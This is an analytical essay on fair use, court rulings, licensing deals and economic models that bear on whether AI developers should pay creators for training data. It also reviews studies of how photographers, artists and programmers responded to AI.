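Of the four fair use factors, the effect on the work's market bears most directly on creators' pay. Judges first ask whether the copy replaces sales of the original. They also consider markets for derived uses, such as translations and films, even if the owner hasn't entered those markets yet. A novelist who has never sold the film rights can still object to an unlicensed film.

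It is harder to decide whether a missing training fee counts as harm, because the court's answer helps determine whether developers pay such fees at all. Suppose developers would pay $1,000 to train on a novel if the law required a licence. If the court treats the $1,000 as a loss, the fourth factor favours the novelist, so training is more likely to need a licence and developers are more likely to start paying. If the court ignores the $1,000, training is more likely to be free, in which case the novelist has no fee to lose.

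American courts have limited this circularity by counting only fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". A federal appeals court used that test in 1994 against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted the lost fees because publishers already sold photocopying licences through a clearing house.

The test works less well for AI, because developers buy licences partly out of fear of losing in court. A company that signs a deal to reduce its legal risk also helps prove that a market exists. Bruni warns in *Training on Trial* that judges can err by using circular reasoning to accept a speculative market, or by dismissing an emerging one too readily.

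Lost sales of the novel itself do not raise this problem, because when a reader asks a chatbot for the story instead of buying the book, the sale is lost regardless of the law on training.

### The California rulings of June 2025

Two judges of the federal court in northern California ruled within days of each other on whether training AI on books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that Anthropic had infringed copyright by building a library of pirated ones. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta even though its copies came from an unlawful source. Both judges refused to count lost fees for licensing books as training data as market harm.

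Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about a different kind of harm, which Chhabria called market dilution. A model trained on romance novels can write thousands of new ones. Even if none copies a protected passage, together they may take readers from human authors. Chhabria thought that this could defeat a fair use defence and that unlicensed training would often be illegal. Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of dilution. Alsup rejected this theory as too speculative, and noted that the plaintiffs in his case had not alleged that the model's output resembled their books.

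Dilution is the harm most likely to reduce the flow of new works, because it lowers what an author can expect to earn from the next book. It fits awkwardly into copyright law, which protects an author's words but leaves style and genre free for anyone to use. It is also hard to attribute to unlicensed copying. Suppose AI romances cut a novelist's sales by 20 per cent, and a model trained only on licensed and public-domain text would have cut them by 18 per cent. Unlicensed copying then cost the novelist 2 per cent of sales, and a rule requiring licences would not prevent the other 18 per cent loss. Nobody has measured the actual shares. The openly licensed models described earlier were useful, but their makers did not test whether readers would buy novels generated by them.

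A court could also ask what difference one author's books made. One romance hardly changes a model, so an author suing alone may be unable to show any dilution, even if romance authors as a group have lost a great deal. Senftleben's proposed levy on AI companies would avoid both problems.

Bruni suggests another theory of harm, which she calls value extraction. Under this theory, training may take value from authors' expression without returning anything to the system that supports new writing, even if no reader switches to AI. The theory is close to the economic argument about the flow of new works, but supporting it would require evidence that authors would write more if developers paid them.

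### The ruling against ROSS

The first American appeals court to decide an AI training case ruled against the developer, a start-up called ROSS Intelligence. ROSS built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, sued ROSS in 2020 over Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion.

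ROSS had commissioned about 25,000 training memos. Each contained a legal question and several passages from court opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" answers were usually the passages that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Anyone was free to use the opinions themselves.

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS's copying of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to ROSS. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original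 work, favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

That reasoning is not circular, because Westlaw could lose subscribers whether or not anyone sold training licences. In 2025, the trial judge had also counted harm to a market for legal AI training data (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*).

The incentive argument is unusually strong in this case. Subscriptions fund the editors who write headnotes for new court opinions. If every rival could train on the headnotes without paying, Thomson Reuters would have less reason to produce them. Protecting the headnotes would restrict access only modestly, since ROSS could have written its questions from roughly ten million free opinions and used the headnotes because that was easier.

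The case also shows that negotiated licensing can fail when a developer wants to replace the owner, because the owner then has good reason to refuse. Thomson Reuters refused to license its headnotes to ROSS. A compulsory licence would have let ROSS use them for a fee. That would have helped users of legal research, but Westlaw might have lost more than the fee brought in.

ROSS closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeal court ruled. The trial judge, Bibas (2025), revised his own 2023 ruling in *Memorandum Opinion*. The earlier ruling had left open whether the training was fair. A small developer that relies on fair use may therefore go out of business before the courts decide whether its use was fair.

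### What the courts have yet to decide

The ROSS decision doesn't settle whether training chatbots on copyrighted work is fair use. Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that ROSS's system was not generative, because it only returned passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect litigants to test her reasoning in the pending cases almost immediately.

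Advocates on each side have drawn predictable conclusions. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the opposing view and criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Merger may well apply to a one-sentence summary of a legal rule.

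In April 2026 the same appeals court had instead leaned toward fair use in a dispute outside AI. UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, had reproduced technical standards that those codes incorporate. The court considered this probably fair use, partly because the standards' owner had failed to prove that the website was taking over its market, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Along with *Kadrey*, the case suggests that evidence of lost sales will matter a great deal in future suits.

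Bruni counted nearly a hundred active American lawsuits over generative AI in March 2026. The combined cases that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. Even the ROSS case is unfinished, because the appeal covered only part of it.

Congress could settle the matter, but the proposals conflict. A bipartisan Senate bill would make developers liable unless they obtain explicit consent before training. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House took the position that training is fair use, recommended leaving the question to the courts, and suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing.

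### Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement

After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over the pirated books. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, and another judge of the same court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers 482,460 works, so the payment comes to $3,109 per work.

Owners will receive a slightly different amount. The lawyers get just over $101 million, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026), and they had asked for about $21 million more for expenses and administration. The rest goes only to people who file claims, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). By April, owners had claimed 440,490 titles. If the court allows all the expenses and accepts all those claims, each title will bring about $3,130, or about $1,560 for an author who splits it equally with a publisher.

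The payment of $3,109 per book reflects the penalties for infringement and the odds at trial. It is not the price of training on a book, because Alsup had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books needed no licence. American law sets a usual minimum of $750 in damages per work and a maximum of $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For this list of books, total damages could range from $362 million to $72 billion. A bestseller and a forgotten textbook bring the same payment, although one may be far more useful to a model.

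The settlement's terms also suggest that Anthropic was paying for piracy. *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records Anthropic's statement that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on the pirated collections. Copyright owners gave up claims over past downloading and copying, but kept any claims over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The release also covers past training, so a small part of the money may have bought protection in case a higher court disagreed with Alsup.

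Under Alsup's ruling, a developer could instead lawfully buy a printed copy of each book and scan it. If a new copy costs $30 and the author's royalty is 10 per cent, the author gets $3. If the developer buys second-hand, the author gets nothing. Anthropic still spent many millions of dollars buying and scanning books. The legal scholar Edward Lee, whom Bruni cites, objects that the rule therefore favours rich companies over start-ups and universities.

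The settlement offers evidence about transaction costs. The administrator gathered addresses from authors' organisations, more than 170 publishers, Amazon and other sources, and notices apparently reached owners of 99.5 per cent of the titles. Administration was estimated to cost $15 million, or $31 per title. Owners claimed 91.3 per cent of the titles, whereas participation in class actions averages below 10 per cent by some estimates, according to Writer Beware.

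These owners were unusually easy to find, because the settlement covered only books with a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration. The judge overruled objections from people left out because they had never registered their books, but they may still sue. The payment was also large enough to make filling in a form worthwhile. Spending $31 to find an owner makes sense if the owner is due $3,000, but not if the owner is due 20 cents for a photograph.

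### Who gets a licensing deal

Jurcys and Fenwick put the number of licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies at about 280 in April 2026. News publishers were early sellers. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in 2023, and Axel Springer, *Le Monde* and the *Financial Times* also reached agreements with the company. The highest reported price is over $250 million, for OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, owner of the *Wall Street Journal* and *The Times*. If the deal runs for five years, as press reports indicated, it is worth about $50 million a year, or half of one per cent of News Corp's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion.

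Few prices for individual works are public. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 per title to let an AI company train on their books for three years, and the publisher would receive the same amount. The head of the photo-hosting site Photobucket said that year that buyers were discussing 5 cents to $1 per picture. In music, Warner settled with the AI song generators Suno and Udio and signed licensing agreements with them, but the prices were not published.

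Many of these agreements cover more than training. A newspaper may also sell the right to show its articles in a chatbot's answers, and a steady supply of new articles. Developers also pay to avoid lawsuits. If a company sees a 40 per cent chance of losing a suit that would cost it $100 million, it gains by paying up to $40 million to avoid the suit, even if the content adds nothing to its model. That part of the price would disappear if courts ruled firmly for developers and rise if they ruled firmly for owners. Today's prices therefore reflect expectations about the courts, which makes them a poor basis for setting a compulsory fee.

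One can read the deals as proof that licensing works. Developers said that they could not license their training data, yet they have signed hundreds of agreements. Prices range from cents for a photograph to hundreds of millions for a news group. A deal with a large owner can also cover its small publications. The AI search company Perplexity gained access to more than 200 local papers through its deal with the newspaper group Gannett.

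The other reading is that licensing works only for owners who are large or well organised. Negotiating a contract costs much the same whether it covers one book or a million articles. If lawyers and staff cost $50,000 per deal, that is 0.02 per cent of the reported price of News Corp's deal but twenty times what a HarperCollins author was offered. HarperCollins authors received an offer because their publisher negotiated for many of them at once, but a self-published novelist or recipe blogger has nobody to do that. Reddit also has a deal with OpenAI, but the payment goes to the company, not to the people who wrote the posts.

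The second reading fits the evidence better for general-purpose training. The known deals come from cases where negotiating was worth the effort, so we cannot use their prices to estimate the cost of licensing everyone else. The deals do show that negotiation is practical for large archives, so a government that wanted AI developers to pay for news or recorded music might not need a compulsory licence.

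Jurcys and Fenwick propose extending the market to individuals by having AI agents negotiate for them. This could make bargaining very cheap, but it would not make an individual blog worth more to a developer. They also warn that the agents might collude.

### How many more books would a payment bring?

The HarperCollins offer is the best available basis for a rough calculation, since it was a payment for training and the author's share is known. The percentage increase in an author's pay depends on what the author otherwise earns from the book. Suppose a typical book brings its author $10,000 in advances and royalties. If the author can count on an extra $2,500, expected pay rises by 25 per cent.

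The film estimates give a low and a high response to higher pay. With Hollywood's elasticity of 0.05, a 25 per cent rise in pay leads to 1.25 per cent more books. With 0.7, near the top of the Indian estimates, it leads to 17.5 per cent more. The table applies both to a country where authors write 10,000 books a year.

| Expected training payment | Other income from the book | Rise in pay | Extra books, low response | Extra books, high response |
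|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500, certain | $10,000 | 25% | 125 | 1,750 |
| $2,500, certain | $50,000 | 5% | 25 | 350 |
| $2,500, with a one in ten chance | $10,000 | 2.5% | 13 | 175 |
| $3, the royalty on one copy | $10,000 | 0.03% | 0 | 2 |

The increase in the first row is not far from the 30 to 43 per cent that copyright could add to Italian composers' fees. Licences need not be exclusive, so if two developers each paid HarperCollins's price, that author's income would rise by 50 per cent. A flat payment per title matters most to authors who earn little. For a book that earns $50,000, the same two payments would add only 10 per cent.

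The third row is closer to what a new author can expect today, and even one in ten may be too high, because HarperCollins made its offer for selected books already in print. The price also probably would not hold if every author could claim it. At $5,000 per title, including the publisher's half, a developer licensing a million new books a year would pay $5 billion. Most of those books would add very little to its model, so the developer would buy fewer or offer less.

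Authors would also have to expect the payment before they started writing. A book begun in December 2026 may not appear until 2029, and by then the courts may have ruled that developers owe nothing for training on it. The Anthropic settlement gives the book's author even less reason to expect payment, since it pays only for books the company had already downloaded.

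## How creators have responded to AI training

The estimates of how many more books training payments would bring used supply elasticities from the film industry. Economists have also directly observed how photographers, illustrators and programmers respond when AI reaches the websites where they post. Human output fell on most of these sites, which Peukert takes as a sign that unpaid training can reduce the supply of new work.

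Output can fall for other reasons too. An illustrator may stop posting because she learns that developers are training on her pictures. She may also stop because AI images take her viewers and customers, which could happen even if developers trained only on other people's work. A programmer may stop answering questions on a public site because people now ask a chatbot instead. A licence directly addresses only the illustrator's objection to unpaid training.

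### Photographers who found their pictures in a dataset

The clearest test of how people react to training itself dates from 2020, two years before AI image generators became widely available. Unsplash, a website where photographers give pictures away, released 25,000 of them for training AI, including commercial systems. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon, Haese and colleagues, 2024) compared photographers whose pictures were in the release with those whose pictures were not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release. Afterwards, the affected photographers uploaded about 40 per cent fewer pictures than the others and were more likely to leave the site, according to *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary by Esade, the university where one of the researchers works.

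Competition can hardly explain the initial fall, because there were few AI images to compete with and the photographs were free. The gap widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar generators made people more aware of what training data was for. By then both groups faced competition from AI, so the widening probably reflects how photographers felt about training. It could also reflect lost business if the generators imitated the pictures in the dataset more closely than other pictures.

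Nobody asked the photographers why they stopped, but professionals and people with many pictures in the dataset reacted more strongly than casual contributors, which suggests that money mattered. Affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, a service that pays contributors and rules out AI training. Because it offers both, their decision to join doesn't show which one they wanted.

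The release reduced total uploads to Unsplash by only about 2 per cent. Since the affected photographers cut their uploads by 40 per cent, this implies that they had supplied roughly one new picture in twenty. Over three years, the variety of new images fell by about 4 per cent and repetition rose by 2.5 per cent. A model trained on the whole web affects nearly everyone who posts there, but they would not necessarily all cut back by 40 per cent. The Unsplash photographers knew that the site had singled out their pictures, and people may resent that more than having their work used along with nearly everyone else's.

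In his report for the European Parliament, Peukert says uploads fell by roughly 20 per cent, half the figure in the study. The discrepancy matters because he uses the lower figure to calibrate an economic model.

### Generators on DeviantArt and LOFTER

On other sites, creators faced AI training and competition from AI at the same time. On 11 November 2022 the art-sharing site DeviantArt launched an image generator called DreamUp and, by default, put every work on the site into the generator's training data. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) followed 6,835 artists whose work the site had featured, comparing digital artists, whose pictures a generator can imitate, with people who make jewellery, dolls, woodwork and other crafts by hand. Among artists who did not use AI, digital artists posted 21 per cent fewer works per month after the launch, relative to craft artists.

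Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had been available for months by then, but most artists on DeviantArt did not object until they learned that the site had enrolled their work. Two days after the launch, DeviantArt changed the default to exclude works unless the artist agreed. Lin's post-launch data run to December 2023, so nearly all of them fall under the more protective rule, yet artists still posted less. DeviantArt's setting could not stop other developers from copying the pictures, and artists who had lost trust in the site may not have trusted the setting either.

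DreamUp also competed with the artists for attention, so training is not the only possible cause. But Lin found no evidence that AI images drew viewers away from human artists on DeviantArt. Lin also found that, among 1,467 artists with Instagram accounts, the digital artists did not cut their Instagram posts relative to the craft artists, even though AI images were spreading beyond DeviantArt.

LOFTER, a Chinese art site, introduced its own generator in March 2023. Lin reports Huang, Fu and Ghose's finding that the site's artists then published 40 to 50 per cent fewer works, and that output stayed low even after LOFTER removed the generator. The removal ended competition from the generator but apparently did not restore the artists' trust. The most prolific artists and those who also posted on other sites cut back more than others.

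Some of LOFTER's missing works may have moved to other sites, in which case the public lost fewer works than LOFTER did. Peukert writes that contributions rose on a competing site that had banned AI, though *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* describes the effects of the ban as mixed.

### Competition from AI images

Goldberg and Lam studied a stock-image marketplace that began to accept pictures made with AI. The policy exposed human contributors to new competition but did not in itself change whether anyone trained on their work. According to Peukert's summary, the number of images made without AI fell by about 20 per cent, and the weaker contributors suffered most. The variety, quality and sales of images on the site all rose. Buyers were therefore better off in the short run, but the concern is whether enough original work will remain to train later models.

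*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found stronger evidence of lost attention on Pixiv, a site for manga- and anime-style art. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who did not mainly work with AI uploaded significantly fewer posts, and viewers bookmarked illustrations less often. Comic artists were less affected, because comics need characters and settings that look the same across panels, which is hard to achieve with a generator.

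Illustrators who drew characters from franchises that AI users had flooded with pictures, such as Pokémon, cut back the most. A general objection to training would be less likely to produce this pattern, although the most popular franchises may also have supplied the most training data. Illustrators with more exposure to AI also changed what they drew, avoiding the tags that AI users favoured and choosing characters from a wider range of franchises.

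| Site | What changed | Fall in human output | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplash | The site released 25,000 pictures for AI training | About 40% among affected photographers | Learning about the training |
| DeviantArt | The site launched a generator and enrolled members' work | 21% among digital artists who did not use AI | Mostly objection to training |
| LOFTER | The site launched a generator and later removed it | 40–50% | Training and competition together |
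| Stock-image marketplace | The site began to accept AI images | About 20% | Competition |
| Pixiv | A prominent image generator became available | Significant among illustrators, smaller among comic artists | Competition |

The effects in the first four studies range from about 20 to 50 per cent, though Peukert calls them strikingly similar in size. Even the two estimates near 20 per cent have different causes. The DeviantArt figure mostly reflects artists' objections to training, which a licence might resolve, while the marketplace figure reflects competition that would continue even if every developer paid for a licence.

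### Were the missing pictures ever made?

Neither the Unsplash photographers nor the DeviantArt artists significantly changed how much they posted on Instagram. Esade's summary concludes that the photographers had not moved there. Lin concludes that the artists were making as much art as before but keeping some of it off DeviantArt.

Both conclusions fit the same pattern. An artist who makes ten pictures a month and posts them all on both sites can cut back to eight on DeviantArt and still post all ten on Instagram. But Instagram data can't show what happened to pictures that people never posted there. A photographer who used Unsplash for landscapes and Instagram for family portraits may have taken fewer landscapes, or may have taken just as many and sold them through an agency or left them on a hard drive.

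If artists are still making pictures but hiding them, the only loss is access to those pictures. A promise about training that artists trusted could bring them back into view without raising anyone's pay. If artists have stopped making the pictures, somebody has to give them a reason to start again. Lin also checked whether artists were keeping their best work off DeviantArt. On Instagram, works they posted on both sites drew more likes than works they posted only on Instagram, and this gap did not change after DreamUp. Artists were apparently withholding a cross-section of their work.

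Publishers can also withdraw works. Gans and colleagues expect some websites that now earn money from advertising to move behind paywalls, so that developers have to negotiate for access. A publisher can gain from this even if AI training doesn't reduce its readership, because a closed archive is easier to sell to developers, but ordinary readers would lose access. Gans and colleagues think requiring licences may be the only workable remedy, since a publisher that can charge developers for an open site has less reason to close it.

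Artists can use Nightshade, a program that alters images so that people can still view them but models trained on them may be damaged. This makes unlicensed copying riskier for developers and could make a licence the cheaper choice.

### Questions that people no longer ask in public

Programmers on Stack Overflow answer one another's questions for free, and AI developers have trained models on the answers. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with its Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions ChatGPT then answered less well. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to these sites. Experienced and inexperienced users alike posted less, and the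 ratings of posts stayed about the same, so the site lost more than beginners' repetitive questions.

The comparison suggests that the decline happened mainly because people had found another place to ask questions. Objections to training would not explain as well why the decline depended on how well ChatGPT answered questions in a given subject.

Wikipedia also relies on volunteer editors. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT would write on the same subject with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, views and edits fell more for those that resembled ChatGPT's writing. Readers sometimes become editors when they notice a mistake, so losing readers may eventually reduce the number of edits even if no editor objects to AI.

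Royalties would do little about either decline. A programmer who earned 20 cents for each answer would still need somebody to post a question. AI developers can instead pay specialists to write answers or check a model's work, which would maintain the supply of training data. But one company might then own the answers, whereas anybody can read Stack Overflow.

A fall in contributions need not lower their quality. In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans modelled a public resource of this kind, which each volunteer wants to be good but hopes others will do the work of improving. In his model, when AI can supply similar contributions, volunteers have more reason to make ones that take more effort, and overall quality rises. The Stack Overflow ratings show no such improvement in the first six months, although ratings are a crude measure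 of difficulty and the volunteers may have needed longer to adjust.

News is different because publishers pay reporters from subscriptions and advertising. Early evidence suggests that AI has hurt readership less than many publishers feared. A 2025 study by Duch-Brown and colleagues, which Peukert cites, found that when Google began to show AI-written summaries above its American search results, total traffic to news sites stayed stable relative to Europe, where the summaries were not yet available. After ChatGPT began to include links in its answers, visits and page views rose, but readers looked at fewer pages per visit.

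These are averages over many sites during an early period, and total traffic can stay stable while some newspapers gain readers and others lose them. Traffic is also only an indirect measure of how many new works are produced, because a publisher may cut staff long after its revenue falls, or beforehand if it expects a fall. To measure the effect on reporting, researchers would have to count original stories and the journalists who produce them.

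### Artists who used the generators

The fall in output on DeviantArt was among artists who did not use AI. About 11 per cent of the artists in Lin's sample used it, and those already on the site posted 55 to 60 per cent more works after the launch. If 100 artists each posted ten pictures a month, and 11 of them posted 55 per cent more while the other 89 posted 21 per cent fewer, total output would fall from 1,000 pictures to about 874, or by 13 per cent. Newcomers who used AI would reduce that loss. They posted more than earlier newcomers had, but their works attracted fewer downloads on average than those of established artists.

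Lin could separate the two groups because artists usually labelled their AI work. DeviantArt also adds its own label to pictures whose files contain traces of an AI generator, and only four of about 8,000 artists who had not disclosed any AI use had received one. Anyone who removed those traces would avoid the label. Counts of new books and songs are harder to interpret because sales catalogues don't normally record how much of a title a person wrote, so the number of titles could rise while the amount of human writing fell.

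AI can also change what creators make. In studies that Peukert reviews, some people who worked with AI produced pieces less like anything that already existed, but the average piece became less novel. He also warns of "model collapse", in which models get worse when trained on the output of earlier models. Extra AI-assisted pictures may therefore please buyers without fully replacing human-made pictures as training data.

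### Pay, credit and control

A training royalty can increase the supply of new works only if creators respond to pay. According to Peukert, Towse found in 1996 that artists spent more time on their art when they expected it to earn more. This is evidence that creators respond to pay, but it doesn't show how many more works a royalty would bring, since an artist may spend the extra hours improving one painting.

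Other research found that payment can weaken people's own reasons for doing something, which economists call crowding out. Blood donors who see donation as a gift, for example, may be less willing to give once they are offered a small payment. Most of this evidence concerns donors, volunteers and civic duties, so it is more relevant to Wikipedia editors and Stack Overflow programmers than to novelists or commercial illustrators, who already sell their work and are unlikely to be put off by another payment.

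AI training can also weaken motives for creating that don't depend on payment. Gans and colleagues point out that some people publish partly for recognition, and others care about what their work is used to communicate. A model's answer seldom credits the people whose work influenced it, and a songwriter cannot know in advance what message a music generator will use her style to convey. Like a loss of income, these losses reduce output by making creating less worthwhile.

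Suppose an amateur photographer gets $20 worth of satisfaction from publishing a picture that takes $15 worth of effort. If unwanted AI training reduces the satisfaction to $12, she stops publishing. She would need at least $3 a picture to resume, far more than the 20 cents an image that a billion-dollar fund might pay. If developers gave her credit or respected her refusal to allow training, that might restore her satisfaction for much less than $3 a picture.

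An American lawsuit over edited films shows that creators may object to a use even if it does not reduce their sales. The company CleanFlicks bought DVDs and distributed versions without the swearing and adult scenes, supposedly to people who would not have bought the originals. Film-makers sued, and the court gave more weight to their right to control the content than to the argument that they had lost nothing. A compulsory licence would pay creators without restoring their control, so it might not bring back the DeviantArt artists who stopped posting in protest.

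### The missing test of a training royalty

The photographers and artists in these studies were reacting to unpaid training or new competition. None of the studies measured the later output of creators who were receiving a lasting royalty for training, and the fall in output they found cannot be used to estimate how much a royalty would increase it. On LOFTER, removing the generator did not bring the works back, and paying creators after they have left a site might not bring them back either.

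Shutterstock's Contributor Fund pays photographers whose pictures the company uses for AI. Luo and colleagues took the revenue-sharing rule in their model from the fund, but they did not measure whether the payments led contributors to upload more. Researchers could test this by comparing contributors who got a large share of their income from the fund with those who got a small share. They would have to account for competition from AI images, which affected both groups, and for the possibility that busy photographers receive larger payments because they upload more.

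New collective licences could provide a cleaner test. ProMarket lists experiments by the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT, which represents writers in Germany. If German writers began to receive regular payments for AI training on a known date and Austrian writers did not, comparing the two groups' new books before and after that date could isolate the effect of the payments. The payments would have to continue for several years, because a novelist cannot plan a book around a single payment.

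The payments would also have to be fairly large. If competition from AI reduced the number of new books by 21 per cent, output would have to rise by about 27 per cent to recover. With the Indian film elasticity of 0.7, that would require a 38 per cent increase in pay. An author who expects $10,000 from a book would need another $3,800, about one and a half times what HarperCollins offered its authors. With Hollywood's elasticity of 0.05, pay would have to rise by more than 500 per cent.

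## Economic models that compare the rules

No government has tried all four rules on AI developers, and nobody has measured how creators respond to a lasting training royalty. Economists therefore rank the rules with models, which use equations to describe how developers, creators and users behave. Peukert's report for the European Parliament gives the fullest ranking and puts a compulsory licence first. In other models, different rules come out best, mostly because the models make different assumptions about bargaining and about how many unused works are left.

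### Value, royalties and welfare

In Peukert's model, the value of AI to its users depends on how many existing works developers can use and how many new ones arrive:

value = stock of works × (coverage to the power 2.88) × (freshness to the power 0.5)

Coverage is the share of the stock that the rule makes available. Freshness is the number of new works divided by the number needed to replace those that have gone out of date, and it cannot exceed one. Coverage has an exponent of 2.88, so losing 2 per cent of the works cuts value by almost 6 per cent. Freshness has an exponent of 0.5, so a 20 per cent fall in the number of new works cuts value by only 10.6 per cent.

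In this model, demand for AI services falls in a straight line as the price rises, and AI companies compete hard enough to keep prices low. Creators receive a percentage of AI sales. A collecting body keeps 10 per cent of that money for administration, which is roughly the European average, and the rest pays for additional works. Welfare is the sum of what users, AI companies and creators gain, minus the cost of the additional works and of running the scheme.

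When AI becomes less useful, welfare falls faster than value because each remaining user gains less and some people stop using it. The triangle of consumer surplus shrinks in both height and width, so its area varies with the square of value. A 20 per cent fall in new works reduces value to 0.894 of its previous level, and 0.894 squared is 0.80, so welfare also falls by 20 per cent.

The demand line comes from a survey that offered Americans real money to give up AI. Its results implied a consumer surplus of about $97 billion a year. Peukert assumes that new works fall by 21.4 per cent when training is unpaid, the figure he estimated from the Unsplash photographers.

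### Who gains and who pays

| Yearly gains, $ billion | Users | AI companies | Creators, after costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | 96.7 | 2.3 | 0.003 | 98.8 |
| Negotiated licences, equal bargaining power | 54.9 | 1.3 | 32.2 | 84.6 |
| Unpaid exception | about 78 | about 2 | 0 | 79.8 |
| Exception with opt-out | about 72 | about 2 | 0 | 73.9 |
| Negotiated licences, owners dictate the price | 25.0 | about 0.6 | 43.0 | 63.6 |

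Peukert reports the exact figures, and the approximate ones follow from his formulas. He presents them as illustrations of the model's mechanisms, not as forecasts.

The gap between the unpaid exception and the compulsory licence comes almost entirely from the assumed fall in new works. If creators kept working as before, the exception would be worth about $101.5 billion under the same formulas, more than any other rule. Taking off 21.4 per cent for that assumed fall gives $79.8 billion.

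Users benefit most from the compulsory licence, even though they pay for it. The royalty roughly doubles the price of AI, but people value AI so highly that only about 1 per cent would give it up as a result. Creators receive about $2.2 billion and spend nearly all of it on making the additional works, which leaves them $3 million. They keep so little because the best fee in the model is the lowest one that gets those works made.

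The reported totals appear to subtract administration costs twice. Under negotiated licences, the gains of the three groups add up to $88.4 billion, but the reported total is $84.6 billion. The difference is the $3.8 billion cost of administration, which had already been deducted to reach the creators' gain of $32.2 billion. If administration costs are counted once, the compulsory licence yields $99.0 billion and its lead over negotiated licences shrinks from $14.2 billion to $10.6 billion, but the ranking of the rules does not change.

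Peukert calls the royalty modest, but his results imply that it amounts to about half of AI sales. Administration costs $243 million, or 10 per cent of royalties, so royalties are $2.43 billion, while AI companies keep about $2.3 billion. The rate is high because the model's market is small. Peukert set American AI revenue at $2.25 billion, starting from OpenAI's reported worldwide revenue of $12 billion in 2025. He also cites an estimate of $7 billion for the American industry. If the market were ten times as large and the new works cost the same, a royalty of about 9 per cent would be enough. The market's growth since 2025 therefore makes a compulsory licence easier to defend.

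A fee that is too low does far more harm in this model than one that is too high. Under the published formulas, setting the royalty ten percentage points above the best level costs society about $0.15 billion a year, because it mostly moves money from users to creators, while setting it ten points too low costs about $7 billion, because some new works are never created. Peukert therefore advises regulators to err slightly on the high side. The American song licence erred on the low side, with its fee fixed at 2 cents for decades.

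All these figures describe American users. In six EU countries, people valued a range of digital services at 64 per cent of the American level on average, so the gain per person would probably be smaller there.

### What holds negotiated licences back

Peukert blames the high cost of finding owners and the resulting patchy coverage, but his calibrated model includes very little of either. It sets administration costs at 10 per cent for both negotiated licences and the compulsory licence, and adds nothing for finding owners.

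In the model, coverage is hardly a problem either. The model estimates how many owners would agree to a licence, starting from the roughly 7 in 10,000 who volunteered their images for training without payment. The share who take part is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is 404.5 times the royalty rate, minus 7.264. That share is 0.07 per cent with no royalty, 4 per cent at a royalty of 1 per cent of AI sales, 70 per cent at 2 per cent and 99 per cent at 3 per cent. The rise is this steep because of the 404.5, which comes from the demand survey, where it is the price in dollars at which nobody would use AI. It is not based on any data about how owners respond to payment.

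In the model, high prices hold negotiated licences back. Administrative costs of $3.8 billion imply royalties of $38 billion, while AI companies keep only $1.3 billion, so copyright owners receive about 97 per cent of AI sales revenue. AI costs about eleven times as much as under the compulsory licence, and a quarter of its users stop using it.

Actual licensing deals are very different. Peukert reports that by September 2025 developers had signed deals worth at least $300 million in total, equal to 2.5 per cent of one year's revenue at OpenAI alone. With a 3 per cent royalty, his formulas give total welfare of about $77 billion. Nearly every owner takes part and the price hardly affects users, but the royalties are too small to bring back the missing works. At realistic prices, negotiated licences therefore produce slightly less welfare than the unpaid exception, though for a different reason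 from the one in the published ranking.

### Why opt-outs come last

An opt-out ranks below a plain exception whatever the exponent on coverage, because it removes works and pays for none, but the size of the gap depends on that exponent. Under the formula, losing 2 per cent of the works should reduce welfare by 11 per cent, but the reported results show a 7 per cent loss.

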